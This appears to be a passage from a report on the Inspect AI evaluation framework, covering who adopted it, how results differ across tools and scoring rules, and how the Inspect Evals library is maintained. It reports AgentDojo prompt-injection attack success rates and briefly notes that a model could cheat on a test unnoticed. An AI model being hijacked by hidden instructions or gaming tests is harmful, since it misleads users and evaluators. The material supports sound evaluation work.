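Even where the evidence survives, the scoring rule can determine which model ranks higher. Published results for TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, cover one run each of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 34 tasks. Haiku scored higher with partial credit, 36% to 22%, but Sonnet fully completed five tasks to Haiku's four.

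Qin and Tong audited AgentDojo separately, outside the 124. It tests whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads can hijack the agent. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Only runs where the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |

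The attacks and their outcomes are the same in both rows. Claude ranks first in both, but Gemini and GPT-4o mini swap places. Qin and Tong classed the second counting rule as disputed and left it out of their main analysis, where the published order holds. The rule is still reasonable, because a user is less likely to notice an attack when the agent has also done its job. Claude came first under all five counting rules they examined, but Gemini beat GPT-4o mini under only three, so anyone who repeats that ranking should also state the rule used.

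## Who uses Inspect, and who maintains the shared tests?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, already had its own testing software when Inspect came out. On 13 November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would retire that software and build all its new evaluations in Inspect.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the team had hesitated to switch. It would lose control over basic design choices. For example, its own software strictly checked that each piece of code received the right kind of data, and Inspect didn't. A tool for everyone would be more complicated than one written for Apollo alone, and the team would have to wait for other people to add new features. Moving its old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

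But Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its tests for partners who used different software, and it hoped Inspect would become the shared standard. It also saw little point in every organisation building its own secure sandboxes. Inspect's developers helped persuade Apollo by often answering complex questions within hours and having many of the features it wanted ready the next morning. Apollo was counting on them to maintain the software for at least a few years, and the eleven releases of October 2026 suggest that they are still doing so.

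In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute cited Apollo's decision and quoted its line about "features which would take us months to build ourselves". The institute took this to refer to secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internals, but in 2024 Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to gain.

### METR runs the same tests twice

METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Its main statistic, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR had used its own software, Vivaria, since 2023. When METR (2026) moved to Inspect in January, it ran five models on the same tasks in both programs:

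| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR attributes this to the models being somewhat sensitive to the prompts and agent program, which differed between the two set-ups. Sonnet 4.5's apparently larger rise may be noise, because its 95% interval under Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes.

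METR was also revising its tasks. On the new set, three models got very similar results in both programs (o3's estimate was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect). Changing the tasks and the software together raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and random variation rather than to the software.

METR lists the version measured mainly with Inspect as its current one, and a staff member has called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR still had to build a good deal around it, including *Inspect Hawk*, an open platform that runs every chosen combination of task, agent and model on Amazon's cloud. Hawk also manages access keys, controls who may see each model's logs, and stores results in a database that staff can search across runs.

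The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its Engineering Playbook into five layers. Inspect and its sandboxes belong to the first two, Evaluate and Isolate. The third, Connect, manages calls to AI companies' models and the cost of those calls. Run gives researchers machines, data and a way to deploy applications. Scale hosts the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For these last three layers, AISI links to code only where a public version exists, so an organisation that adopts the Playbook may still have to write some of the software itself.

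### Other routine users

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rebuilt its public benchmark database around Inspect in early 2025. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question and shows them in Inspect's log viewer (Epoch AI, *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). It lightly adapted two tests from Inspect Evals and wrote its own Inspect code for others, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

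Published logs provide the kind of evidence that Qin and Tong often couldn't find, but Epoch AI withholds the logs for one mathematics test because of a copyright question, and shows only ten public questions from FrontierMath. It also blocks bots from the log viewer to keep the questions out of training data, so readers must solve a short puzzle before opening a log.

Epoch AI's results don't always match those reported by model developers. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it can't identify them because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Readers can trace Epoch AI's score to individual answers, but they can't use Inspect to recover another tester's unpublished settings.

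Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has built Inspect into its own products. Its testing toolkit, *Lighteval*, can use several programs to run a model, and the company names Inspect as the preferred one. Some of the toolkit's tests don't work with Inspect yet, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate your model with Inspect-AI*. In February 2026, the company began letting benchmark owners host leaderboards beside their datasets, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). The owners describe each test in a file format based on Inspect's, so a developer could follow Inspect's conventions without choosing Inspect.

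### Governments and AI companies

Most of the evidence that other governments use Inspect is second-hand. In August 2025 AISI reported that it had helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandbox plugins. A month later an AISI researcher wrote, in a statement published by Arcadia Impact, that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. CAISI staff also helped write the seven-step method for analysing logs. This is good evidence that CAISI uses Inspect, but it doesn't show how much of CAISI's testing depends on it. AISI also says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but it doesn't name them.

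Among AI companies, Anthropic has made the most extensive public use of Inspect. It built Petri on Inspect and later handed Petri over to Meridian Labs. In Petri, one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested, inventing users and tool results as it goes, and another model grades the transcripts. Petri is good evidence that a leading developer trusted Inspect as a base for research, but not of how much of Anthropic's pre-release testing runs on Inspect.

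Contributing code is weaker evidence of use, because someone may contribute once, perhaps to make a particular model work with Inspect, and never run a large evaluation. Allaire counted more than 50 contributors in November 2024, including people from frontier labs and other countries' safety institutes, and AISI counted more than 240 in June 2026.

However, some outside code has become part of the main tools. A developer with a small grant through Manifund, a charitable funding site, wrote software for running tests made for Harbor, another evaluation framework. The developer says Meridian Labs based its own Harbor package on this software. UK AISI also lists extensions from other organisations, such as Transluce's Docent, which summarises and searches agent transcripts.

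Download counts are even harder to interpret, because automated systems often install a package again each time they run, and one team can account for thousands of downloads. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded 1,939,719 downloads of Inspect in one month. The count is undated, but the site had last updated its copy of the project's details on 29 August 2025. None of these numbers measures how many important decisions, such as whether to release a model, depend on tests run in Inspect.

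### How the shared library grew

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a few examples for people learning Inspect. AISI launched it as a separate project that November with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. From January 2025, AISI paid Arcadia Impact to manage it.

Volunteers did much of the early work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia Impact organised them into five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. Each volunteer chose a published benchmark and wrote a plan covering its scope, scoring and how to verify the result. After the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, the volunteer who wrote it wrote the code. Pairs of volunteers checked each other's work on part of the data.

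The library had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 90 by that September. In *About the Register*, written around the time of the May 2026 changes, the Inspect Evals maintainers counted more than 120 implementations containing more than 200 tasks. One implementation can hold several tasks, such as the easy and hard versions of a test, so the "200+ evaluations" AISI advertises is a count of tasks.

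AISI's documentation gives a separate figure of over 200 for the benchmarks in its full listing, UK AISI's *Evals*, which combines Inspect Evals with Meridian Labs' Harbor package. Some names appear twice in the listing. DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, has one version in which the model writes code directly and another that uses an agent. Frontier-CS has 238 problems in Inspect Evals but 172 in the Harbor version, which leaves out the research problems. A score for either benchmark is hard to interpret unless the tester says which version it came from.

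### Checking a copy against the original

Volunteers were mostly reimplementing other people's tests, so the maintainers needed to check whether each copy gave similar results to the original. Abbas and colleagues ran frontier models on part of each test and looked for scores within 5% of the published ones. Larger gaps were fairly common, often because the original authors hadn't published details such as the temperature setting.

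Contributors were supposed to run this check on the whole dataset when they could, but because of cost they often used a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. If the published score is 60%, the 5% means percentage points, and a contributor runs 100 questions from a much larger set, a perfect copy would miss the target range about a quarter of the time. A faulty copy that lowered the model's true accuracy to 55% would still pass about half the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small subsets add noise and can miss rare cases.

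Agent tests are harder to check this way because they often have few samples and an agent may fail all of them. Contributors had to read the logs of these tests to make sure that a broken tool wasn't causing the failures. Someone had to repeat these manual checks after every update to a test.

### What users found wrong

By September 2025 the maintainers were short of staff. They had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time workers, up from 1.5, but AISI's budget covered only 1.2. Arcadia Impact appealed for another $50,000 to cover three months and raised it from several donors. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, contributed $10,000 and argued that a large funder should give hundreds of thousands or millions.

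The appeal drew on interviews with more than a dozen evaluation researchers and engineers, and on detailed feedback from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. They reported several kinds of fault:

- Some tests crashed because of errors in the code.
- Others failed silently. A badly configured tool could lower a score, or a model could cheat without anyone noticing.
- Updates to other software could stop a test or change its behaviour. Version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face package stopped some tests from working.
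- Users who wanted a different scorer, solver or sandbox often had to edit the test's source code.
- Large runs, with hundreds of copies in parallel, were hard to manage.

Users didn't fully trust the tests, so they ran their own quality checks, and different teams repeated the same work, which the library was meant to reduce. Arcadia Impact was asking for money and had a reason to stress unmet needs, but it was also admitting faults in its own product, which makes the list more believable. It didn't publish how many tests had each fault.

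The same appeal included praise from AISI staff. One researcher called the library "core to the work I do", and another said it let the team test models on a much wider range of tasks. Arcadia Impact had requested these statements, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion. Some AISI staff relied on the library in their daily research, while one said running its general tests was something the Autonomous Systems team "used to do" quite a bit. Teams also use familiar benchmarks to check that a new model's connection and settings work before an important testing exercise.

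### A list of tests kept elsewhere

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. An author now keeps a new test in a separate public repository and submits a short file that points to it. The Inspect Evals documentation lists the test and explains how to install and run it. The older tests remain in the package.

The maintainers found two conflicts that a single package couldn't resolve. Tests need fixed versions of other software to stay reproducible, but different tests may need incompatible versions. Users want thorough checks, but a long review discourages people from sharing their work. Installing registered tests separately prevents an update to one from breaking another.

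Each listing points to a commit, an exact saved version of the author's code. Users who follow the listing don't get the author's later changes until someone updates the listing. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also delays bug fixes.

An automatic check confirms that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that the test's name isn't already taken. Anthropic's Claude then reviews the code for new entries and important changes. According to the Inspect Evals register guide, Claude looks for a dataset and a scorer, compares the description with what the code does, and searches for dangers such as password theft or model-written code that runs without a sandbox. Maintainers can override its objections.

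These checks don't compare scores with published results, which volunteers used to do. Authors can also get a test listed without following the maintainers' guidance on scope, validity and scoring, so they are now more responsible for its quality. Whoever updates the commit vouches for the test at that version, and users have to decide whether to trust that person. The maintainers plan to show which quality standards each test meets, and they are considering minimum standards for entry.

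This seems a reasonable trade-off for a small team, as long as users don't mistake a listing for approval. An unchecked test is still easier to find and inspect in a public list than inside a private organisation.

### Fixing the older tests

Generality Labs, the present maintainer, still looks after the tests inside the package. Some problems are outside its control: Inspect Evals notes that the dataset for MATH, a collection of competition problems, went offline after a copyright complaint. For problems that authors and maintainers can fix, Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* offers detailed advice:

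| Fault | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|
| An outside dataset changes | Download a fixed version of it |
| A broken test keeps running | Let unexpected errors stop the run |
| An agent runs out of time or steps | Have a capable model attempt the task, and set the limits accordingly |
| Users can't replace a scorer or grader | Keep the parts of a test independent of one another |
| A grader model's standards differ from an expert's | Start with 50–100 human ratings and use them to adjust the grader's scores |

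The last remedy deals with the error from a grader that is consistently too generous. Ordinary confidence intervals account for the choice of samples but not for this error.

These standards used to be a condition for entering the library. In Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers now recommend that authors use them to check their own work. For changes to the package itself, they still require code tests and a trial run on a few samples. Anyone making a change that could affect scores should also give the test a new version number, so that people can tell old results from new ones.

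By 23 November 2026 the maintainers had also stopped accepting code changes from the public. According to the UK AI Security Institute's package page, only people they have approved in advance can submit them. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the Inspect logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge how serious it is and what caused it.
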